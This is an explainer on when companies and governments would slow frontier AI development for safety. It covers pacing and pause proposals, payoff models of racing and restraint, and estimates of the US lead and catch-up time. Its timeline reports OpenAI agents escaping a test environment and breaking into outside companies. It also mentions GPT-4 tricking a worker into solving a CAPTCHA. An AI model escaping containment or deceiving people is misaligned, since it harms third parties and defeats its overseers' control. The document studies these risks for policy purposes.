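# When a country or company would agree to slow AI development for safety, and how to recognise that point

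## What slowing AI development means, and which threshold is in question

Slowing AI development means deliberately reducing the speed at which AI models become more capable, usually so that work on making them safe can keep up. The proposal mainly concerns *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level in existence. Only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, come close to that level. Governments are also involved, since a state can make its companies slow down or urge them to hurry. For years the people who asked for a slowdown were mostly outside the industry. In 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, co-founders and chief scientists of the leading companies began calling for one too.

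A company or government that wants a slowdown may still not carry one out. Whether it would depends on how much danger it sees, what it hopes to gain by continuing, how far ahead it is, what it expects its rivals to do, and how well anyone can verify a slowdown. An actor's *slowdown threshold* is the combination of these factors at which it would slow down.

### How a model comes about, and where a developer can slow

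Developers build a frontier model in stages. In *pretraining*, the developer runs a very large neural network over enormous amounts of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the data well. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use, so the developer trains it further to turn it into a product. The developer first shows it examples of good answers, then sets it tasks and strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores, a method called *reinforcement learning*. Much of a model's ability to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer by itself, comes from this later training. Staff then test the model and start using it in their own work, often well before any customer does. Public release comes last, and the developer can limit it to chosen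 customers or withhold it.

A developer can slow at any of these stages. Delaying a release keeps the model away from customers and from people who would misuse it, but the company's researchers can still use it to develop its successor. Halting a training run generally denies researchers the new model but leaves released models available. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, the models already on sale stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A developer can also restrict only its internal use of a model. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised a *waiting period* of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

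The effect of a pause depends on what the company stops, and small-scale research is easy to overlook. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) distinguishes a company that stops only its frontier training runs from one that also stops small experiments aimed at better capabilities. The first company can keep finding more efficient methods and apply them all at once when the large runs resume, recovering some of the lost time. The effect also depends on the danger, since holding back a release does a lot against misuse by outsiders but very little against a model that gets out of control inside the company.

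### Slowdown, pause and pacing

A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which AI capabilities advance. A *pause* stops a stated activity, such as training a new model, for a time. *Pacing*, the companies' own term since July 2026, means deliberately slowing progress without halting it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has done most to define it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means that companies take enough time to align their models (get them to pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted to slow down but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get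 there first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely.

The distinction between these words is less sharp than this suggests. Amodei called the postponed pretraining run a delay, while StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called it a pause. By the definition above, a pause in one activity can be part of a policy of pacing.

People disagree about whether slowing AI development is enough or whether it should stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and argues that a driver who has no idea where the edge is gains little by slowing to 50 and ought to stop. (After reading the sequel, which gives a figure of 14 days, Häggström revised the 50 to 85.) The comparison is strong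 if the fog never lifts, but Amodei's case for pacing assumes it will. He thinks an extra year or two of studying present models, before the critical levels of capability arrive, could greatly reduce the risk. That argument supports a delay of a year or two, and Häggström is right that two weeks is not comparable.

*Unilateral restraint* is holding back without any promise from rivals to do the same. *Conditional restraint* is holding back only if named rivals do so too, or only if a named event occurs. Actual proposals often mix the two. In Irving's plan, one company stops its capability work alone, using its own definition of that work, and moves the staff to alignment and products, but it resumes training if the others do not follow. Irving doubts that a company would always accept a conditional promise more readily than an unconditional one, even if it risks less, because a conditional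 promise obliges the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do.

### Why speed became a safety question

*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. As long as people do the research, progress depends on a workforce that grows slowly. Once models do it, each gain in capability also improves the workforce that produces the next gain, so progress can accelerate. How much it would accelerate is uncertain, since experiments still need chips and time.

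The idea of recursive self-improvement is old, but in 2026 AI companies began to discuss it in accounts of their own work. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. They reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Eight times as much code need not mean anything close to eight times the progress. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that full recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable, though Clark thought models might be capable of it within two years, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Outside opinion was split. Scientific American ran the headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, while the Council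 on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* faulted the company for understating the risks. By September Amodei was much less cautious, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

This makes speed itself a matter of safety. Suppose evaluators need three months to examine a new model and get its faults repaired. They have time to spare if a new generation arrives once a year, but if one arrives every two months, the developer is already training the successor before anyone has finished with the current model. The developer may well be using the current model to do it, so an undetected fault could pass from one generation to the next. The danger then depends on how fast safety work moves relative to capability work, and a developer can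 reduce it by speeding up the first or slowing down the second. In the passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026), Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the second option, the ability to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up.

Companies also hope for the first option, in which AI models speed up safety research along with everything else. If that worked well enough, they would not need to slow development to keep the ratio acceptable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls these plans "nebulous" and does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence.

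### Right, willing, believable

People who argue about slowing AI development often treat three questions as one: when slowing would be right, when a particular country or company would be willing to slow, and when others could believe that it had slowed.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much AI development must slow to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international deal, and resume only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem set on racing. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small while development continues.

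Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step is, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A company could be excellent at the first and very bad at the second. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers described a similar problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

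Willingness is hard to see from outside. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI can be built safely, "we would stop". Even if he is sincere, that condition is a belief held inside one company, and a rival in San Francisco or Beijing can neither observe it nor base its plans on it. Amodei proposes using an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. He describes this as the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

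The slowdown threshold is a question of both willingness and belief. The two are linked because an actor that will slow only if its rivals do must first be able to find out whether they have. The question of what is right matters indirectly, through each actor's opinion about the danger.

### The pause that nobody took

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. The institute's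 *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested the total computation in a training run as a workable proxy for whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4.

Institute staff wrote the text after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Bengio signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the count eventually reached 31,810. (Some early names were false; pranksters or worse had added them before the institute tightened its checks.)

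No leading developer stopped. The institute had believed that the companies "themselves would like a pause" and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the competitive pressure. Nobody tested that belief, because no company went first. The plan was also partly circular, because verifying a pause requires methods such as tracking large pools of computing power, which the institute hoped would be developed during the pause.

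Three and a half years later, Amodei says the idea "made little sense back then". He judges it by what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

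Slowing down earlier would arguably also have helped, and most of the support for this is in the institute's 2023 text. The institute wanted time not only for alignment research but also for shared safety protocols, outside audits, new regulators, liability rules and public funding for safety research, none of which requires a highly capable model to experiment on. Several of these resemble Amodei's 2026 proposals for outside evaluators, common safety standards and legislation. There was also some model behaviour to study in 2023. The institute cited OpenAI's own documentation of how GPT-4 could be prompted into tricking a worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, although this is a much weaker form of deception than a model deceiving someone without being told to.

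Amodei is more convincing on the laboratory science, because a six-month pause in 2023 would probably have taught researchers little about the systems that now cause concern. The reply seems stronger on institutions, which take years to build and could have been built between 2023 and 2026. Six months would not have been enough to build them, as the institute admitted at the time, but it hoped the pause would help channel the political will.

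### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **22 March 2023:** the Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a six-month pause.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Claude Mythos model can find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software.
- **4 June 2026:** Anthropic becomes, by Axios' account, the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.
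- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies, an incident that led it to pause its own training.
- **28 July 2026:** Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports the employees' statement.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for the industry to slow its pace.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei announces the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports.
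- **1 December 2026:** Lifland answers with the call to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

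## When slowing pays: perceived risk, the prize and the rival's choice

An actor that slows down gives up some of the prize and avoids some of the danger, and how much of each depends on what its rival does at the same time. Game theory, the usual tool for analysing such choices, assigns a number, called a *payoff*, to how much each player values every combination of moves, then identifies the best move against each move by the other side. For AI these numbers are largely guesses, but writing them down still lets us ask how dangerous AI would have to be before stopping became some actor's best choice.

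### Four outcomes for two countries

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets up a game between two countries that each either pause work on AI capabilities or advance. If both pause, each receives C, the payoff of cooperation. A country that advances alone receives T, and the country that waits meanwhile receives S. If both advance, each receives R, the payoff of a race. With Gan's baseline values, one country's payoffs are:

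| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| Country advances | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

Behind these numbers are a few ingredients. Y is what survival is worth to the country, whoever controls advanced AI. Z is the extra value of controlling it, which is the prize. A country that advances alone takes the whole prize, while two countries that both pause or both race divide it, with a share χ for the country in question. Advancing costs c and pausing costs d, which is less. A catastrophe destroys Y and Z together, with probability p₀ if nobody advances, p₁ if one country does and p₂ if both do. The formulas are:

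- C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d
- T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
- R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

Each formula multiplies what the country would have if it survived by the chance of surviving, then subtracts the cost. Gan sets Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = ½, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, with catastrophe probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. So C is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, and T is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2.

If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, the country gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each country therefore advances whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by pausing together. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Gan then asks how much monitoring would hold two such countries to a pause, and for how long. The answer depends partly on catch-up time, the months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped.

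### Three ranges of risk

The dilemma depends on the risks Gan chose, and it disappears if they are high enough. The following calculation is this reference's own. It keeps Gan's baseline but lets a single number p be the chance of catastrophe whenever anyone advances, whether one country or two. C stays at 2.5, and the other payoffs become:

- T = 5(1 − p) − 0.8 = 4.2 − 5p
- R = 3(1 − p) − 0.8 = 2.2 − 3p
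- S = (1 − p) − 0.2 = 0.8 − p

Suppose the rival pauses. Advancing is better if T exceeds C, that is if 4.2 − 5p > 2.5, which holds when p is below 0.34. Now suppose the rival advances. Advancing is better if R exceeds S, that is if 2.2 − 3p > 0.8 − p, which holds when p is below 0.70. One value of p from each of the resulting ranges shows the difference:

| Risk p | If the rival pauses: advance / pause | If the rival advances: advance / pause | What pays |
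|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 / 2.5 | 1.6 / 0.6 | Advancing, in either case |
| 0.5 | 1.7 / 2.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 | Doing what the rival does |
| 0.8 | 0.2 / 2.5 | −0.2 / 0.0 | Pausing, in either case |

Below 0.34 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because each country would advance even if it were certain that its rival would not. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty or a good chance of getting caught, can hold them back.

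When the perceived risk p is between 0.34 and 0.70, the two countries are in an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. If both are pausing, neither wants to change, and the same is true if both are racing. Two countries that would each prefer to stop can therefore keep racing because each doubts the other. Given these payoffs, a country that thinks its rival will pause with probability q does better by pausing once q exceeds (1.4 − 2p)/(3p − 0.3). The confidence it needs falls as the perceived risk rises, from two-thirds at a risk of 0.4 to one-third at 0.5 and only about 13% at 0.6. Above 0.70, each country pauses even if the other does not.

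A larger prize raises both thresholds. Doubling Z to 8 makes C = 4.3, T = 8.2 − 9p and R = 4.2 − 5p, while S stays the same. Advancing is then the better choice against a paused rival up to p = 3.9/9, about 0.43, and against an advancing rival up to p = 3.4/4, or 0.85. As Z grows further, the upper threshold approaches 1, so a large enough prize makes pausing alone the worse choice at almost any risk. The lower threshold never passes 0.55, because a country that pauses together with its rival keeps half the prize, so above that risk no prize is large enough to make advancing against a paused rival worthwhile.

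In July 2026 Axios described the position of the American AI companies as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because any company that slows alone risks defeat. That risk suggests they are below the upper line, but not that they are below the lower one, since a company in an assurance game would also refuse to slow alone. An assurance game differs from a prisoner's dilemma in that a company would slow if it were sure that its rivals had stopped, and no company has yet been in that position.

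### What moves the lines

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of an extreme disaster would not necessarily stop a race. According to the paper, a catastrophe shared by everyone enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and its size does not affect the choice.

In the game above, this holds only when the rival is advancing anyway. Y then appears in both R and S, multiplied by the same chance of survival, so it cancels. The upper line, 1 − (c − d)/(χZ), does not contain Y, so a country that valued survival ten times as much would still not stop alone until the risk reached 0.70. When the rival has paused, however, the country's own advance creates the danger, and Y does not cancel. Raising Y from 1 to 10 lowers the lower line from 0.34 to about 0.19, so the severity of a catastrophe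 matters a great deal to an actor whose restraint would prevent it.

This also shows a weakness in using a single p, which implies that a country pausing alone makes nobody safer and only saves itself 0.6 in costs. Gan's baseline is more realistic because a second racer adds 20 percentage points to the risk. If that gap is kept, pausing alone becomes the better choice once the risk from one racer reaches 0.40, and the range in which the choice depends on trust shrinks to between 0.34 and 0.40. An actor's willingness to pause alone therefore depends heavily on whether it thinks its own programme adds to the danger. An actor that considers itself the careful one will tend to think the world is safer if it wins.

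### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Carlsmith considers an actor that believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. The actor has good reason to rush if its competitor is rushing, since winning lowers the risk and gives it a better future if humanity survives. But if the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the gain in influence can easily be too small to justify that. Carlsmith concludes that AI development may resemble a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma, and that pessimism about rivals can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rivals will race will race too, which gives them reason to do so. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description and argues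 that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Whether restraint is the better choice in this example depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future led by one's own side is worth 1, and a future led by the rival is worth v. Mutual restraint is assumed to lead to a future halfway between the two sides' futures, worth (1 + v)/2. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so holding back is better when v is above one-ninth. An actor that considers domination by its rival nearly as bad as extinction would still rush. Most people would presumably put v well above one-ninth, but the people who make the decision may not.

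The best objection to the argument, which Carlsmith also raises, is that an actor that does not believe in the danger will race whatever the others do, and may not even want everyone to slow down. This can make a seriously worried rival race too. Suppose that, in the three-range calculation, one country believes p is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.5. The sceptical country advances in any case. The worried one would gladly pause if the sceptic did, but it knows the sceptic will advance, so it races too, for 0.7 instead of 0.3.

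An agreement is still possible between them, since even the sceptic values a mutual pause at 2.5 and a race at only 1.6. It would need enforcement, because the sceptic would also gain by cheating. But this relies on Gan's assumption that the loss from pausing is smaller than the loss from racing, and somebody who expects AI to cure diseases and enrich the country may think the opposite. If the loss from pausing rises from 0.2 to 1.4, a country that puts p below 0.30 prefers the race to a mutual pause and would refuse to sign. Others would have to persuade it that the danger is real before negotiating terms.

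Serious estimates of the danger differ enough to change a country's best choice. Gan runs the underlying simulation of AI development with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, and again with 25%. If these are read as values of p, they fall on opposite sides of both lines. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. At 15%, a country with Gan's payoffs would advance if its rival paused, because advancing would yield 3.45 and pausing 2.5.

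Great fear of AI can also weaken an agreement to pause, which relies partly on each side's threat to resume if the other cheats. At the higher of Gan's two risk levels, the leading country would rather keep waiting than resume in response to a secret advance, so its threat isn't credible until some months of safety research have made a race more survivable. This hardly matters between equally frightened countries, since neither wants to advance. But a sceptical country facing a frightened one can advance and expect no response.

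### What rivals know about each other

Believing that a rival is close behind can matter as much as believing that the technology is dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is skill minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At its maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

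In this model, more enmity always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, knowing more about skill can also raise the risk. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2 (so skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution), the formulas give a disaster risk of zero if the teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows everyone's. The risk is highest in the last case because a team that can see a rival just behind it cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But sometimes the risk is lower when teams know everyone's skill than when each knows only its own. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, it is 67% in the first case and about 78% in the second.

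Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. In their model, open information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races it is safer, because rivals who find that they are far apart compete less, and cutting corners does little to improve the chances even of those who are close. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

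Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their result with two episodes from October 1957. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force, unable to check, believed the United States was far behind. Secrecy made this race worse, as the United States built missiles quickly and by 1961 had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. In the space race, openness made things worse. The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, publicly proved that the Soviet Union was narrowly ahead in satellites, and the United States launched its own within four months. Both episodes were picked to fit the model and involve the same two rivals in the same month, so they are slight evidence for a general rule. They do show that a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race that the facts would not have justified.

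In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, players choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other's choices. Allowing them to respond changes the value of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change their speed of development at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced of their AI models is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster, and the risk can grow with the gap. Each company can see the other speed up and do the same, so the prospect of a renewed race gives both a reason to hold back. Secrecy makes a shared slower pace harder to sustain, because if companies keep new models internal for a long time before release, one can build up a large lead before the other notices. Whether rivals should know more about each other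 therefore seems to depend on whether they can still respond to what they learn.

### How far to trust the model

Gan acknowledges that the paper's values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and the thresholds of 0.34 and 0.70 that depend on them are no better founded. An estimate of 40% is therefore not enough to conclude that the United States and China are now in an assurance game.

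The pattern is more trustworthy than the numbers, because models built on other assumptions reproduce it. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low risk, while both racing and a shared slower pace are stable at intermediate risk. At high risk, the slower pace remains stable but universal racing does not. The boundaries between these ranges are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of development, α is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which a rival's capability reduces it. The middle range therefore widens as a rival's progress does more harm to a company's profit. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because a company that keeps pace with safety then gives up less growth. In one of their examples from the middle range, a leader that slows down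 while its rival races throughout earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, but that loss is enough to deter it from slowing.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country's chance of winning depends on its lead, and a catastrophe can be worse than losing everything. Each country has one threshold for pausing if its rival pauses and another for pausing alone. When the countries are exactly level in a winner-takes-all race where small leads matter, the formulas imply that a country pauses alongside its rival only if a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and pauses alone only if it would be nearly 9 times as bad. With more uncertainty about who would win, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The model also has a case, possible only when the countries differ, in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races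 because it sees a chance to win.

All these models treat a country or a company as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government also competes against the opposition party, with a presidential election every four years, and may put winning ahead of the country's long-term interests. Within a company, researchers, directors and investors can also have quite different opinions about p. The company's slowdown threshold is then closer to that of whoever can overrule the others than to the members' average.

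Companies also differ from countries in how much of the harm from a catastrophe they would bear. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies count only their own lost profits, and the paper notes that they would hold back more readily if they counted losses to society. In the three-range calculation, for example, a company that cared only about the prize (Y = 0) would advance against a paused rival up to a risk of 0.40, while a public that valued survival at 10 would want it to stop at about 0.19. Between those figures, the company gains by advancing even when everyone agrees on how large the risk is.

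## How much of a lead an actor can spend on caution

The actor in the lead can pause, work on safety research and resume before anyone passes it, an option the payoff table leaves out. During that pause, it doesn't need a promise from its rival or a way to verify one. How cautious an actor can be on its own therefore depends on how long its lead is. Estimates of the United States' lead over China range from about six months to about a year.

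### Current estimates of the lead

In a November 2026 essay, excerpted by StanislavKrym, Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stops alone may therefore lose its lead over other American companies within a few months. Only a government that holds back all its companies at once can use the longer lead over China.

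Amodei gives no method for these figures, though he sees his own company's unreleased models. Outside estimates are somewhat lower. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at about four to eight months, also by judgement. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the American frontier.

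Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, measures the gap in performance rather than time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, then by 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and once a test is nearly solved, all good models score about the same on it. Public scores also leave out models that companies keep private, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April. By late November, the gap was expected to widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because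 of American chip controls and a crackdown on copying.

### Catch-up time

A six-month lead does not mean that the leader can stop for six months. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down, because Chinese developers get some of their capabilities from the United States. They mention smuggled chips and espionage but focus on *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the leader stops improving its models, followers no longer get better outputs from it to train on.

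Gan turns this idea into a formula for catch-up time. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader stops, a the progress that the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower's speed is then a plus δ times whatever gap remains. Its own research continues at the same rate, but the learning dries up as there is less left to learn. The gap reaches zero after

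- T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, the lead in months was G/(a + δG).

In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. Call the initial gap 100 points. The formula then implies that the follower closes 13.3% of the gap each month by learning and adds 3.4 points by its own research. It starts at 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it could keep that speed up:

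| Months after the leader stops | Gap left | Monthly gain from learning | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

If each month of lead is still worth 16.7 points, a four-month lead over the same follower gives the leader 9.7 months, and an eight-month lead gives it 13.8. Doubling the lead adds only about four months because the follower closes the first half of the larger gap quickly by copying.

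Gan's model assumes the twelve months rather than deriving them. Gan takes the figure from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and calculates what share of the follower's progress must come from learning from the leader for this to be true. Nobody has measured that share, but it would have to be 94% with a lead of four months, 80% with six months and 58% with eight.

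A much shorter estimate comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think an American pause alone might buy around six months. They do not derive the figure, but it is what the formula gives for a six-month lead if China learns nothing from the United States. (Even a joint American and Chinese pause, they add, would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.)

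Catch-up time is probably between six and twelve months. In a fuller version of the model, in which computing power grows, Gan lowers the share of learning from 81% to 61% and then 41%, and catch-up time falls from 12 months to 9.1 and then 7.6. At 81%, the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. That figure seems low for China. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing capacity of Huawei's chips alone at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips.

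For a single American company, the correction instead shortens the lead. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it, a six-month lag takes only 4.4 months to close, because the follower now has more chips than the leader had when it did the same work. By the same calculation, a three-month lead would last about two and a half months, and less if the follower learned from the leader.

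A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the 100-point example, the follower never overtakes a leader that keeps moving at 3.4 points a month or more, about a fifth of its former speed. But the gap still shrinks, settling at about 37 points if the leader moves at half speed. From there, the leader could stop completely for 6.8 months, instead of twelve, before the follower caught up. A leader that slows early therefore has less time left for a pause later, when the danger may be greater.

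### What a lone pause buys

To estimate the value of the time, Gan simulates the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human experts in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the simulation, the monthly chance of catastrophe rises with model capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. The probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader first pauses alone for twelve months and moves its research computing power to safety, and 27% if both pause for twelve months.

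In the simulated race, a pause by the leader alone reduces the risk almost as much as a mutual pause of the same length, because the leader's own models account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk. A mutual pause can last longer, however. After 24 months it brings the risk down to 7%, whereas a leader pausing alone has to resume development after 12 months or lose its lead. How the leader uses its computing power during that year also matters a great deal. If all of it goes to serving customers, the risk is still 71%.

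These low figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the top level, for example because that country uses its AI to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere. If the follower goes on to reach the same level with weaker safety research, the risk is 94% after a lone pause and 99% after a race. The assumption is strong because it requires the winner to be able and willing to neutralise its rival's programme, which is what the rival fears.

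Without that assumption, pausing alone helps mainly if the leader's safety results reach the other side. When the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% falls to 47%. A leader that pauses alone therefore has good reason to publish its safety findings, even though a competitor will read them.

The 75% starting risk for a single country at full speed and the 18-month length of the period are also assumptions. If the period lasts 36 months instead, and the danger still ends at the first arrival, even the best-timed lone pause leaves a 49% risk.

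Some domestic rules increase global risk when a rival is racing. Gan tests a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows development just enough to stay below it, and a rule that lets researchers use models to develop new ones only after they have reached a certain age. If the follower is ignored, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the age rule lowers it to 68%. With the follower racing, global risk rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and 87% under the age rule. Both rules slow the leader late, when its models are most capable, which lets the follower catch up at a dangerous level. A fixed division of computing power, with 5% for capability research, 25% for safety and the rest for customers, spreads the delay over the whole period and lowers the risk to 41%.

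The AI Futures Project, by contrast, had argued that late delay is worth more, because going too fast is riskier then and smarter AI models can help with the safety work. That is a good argument for a leader that still has its lead by then, but Gan's simulation suggests that rules which slow only the leader can use up the lead at that stage.

### Lengthening the lead

A government can also gain time by slowing the follower. Restricting chips slows the follower's own research, while better security and limits on distillation reduce what it learns from the leader. By Gan's formula, if the lead is six months and catching up takes twelve, a 10% cut in either the follower's research or its learning adds about 0.6 months. If the lead is four months and catching up still takes twelve, a 10% cut in learning adds 0.8 months and the same cut in research adds 0.4. In the fuller simulation, slowing the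 follower's own research by a quarter extends catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving its rate of learning extends it to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time to pause longer, the risk falls from 29% to 24% in the first case and to 18% in the second.

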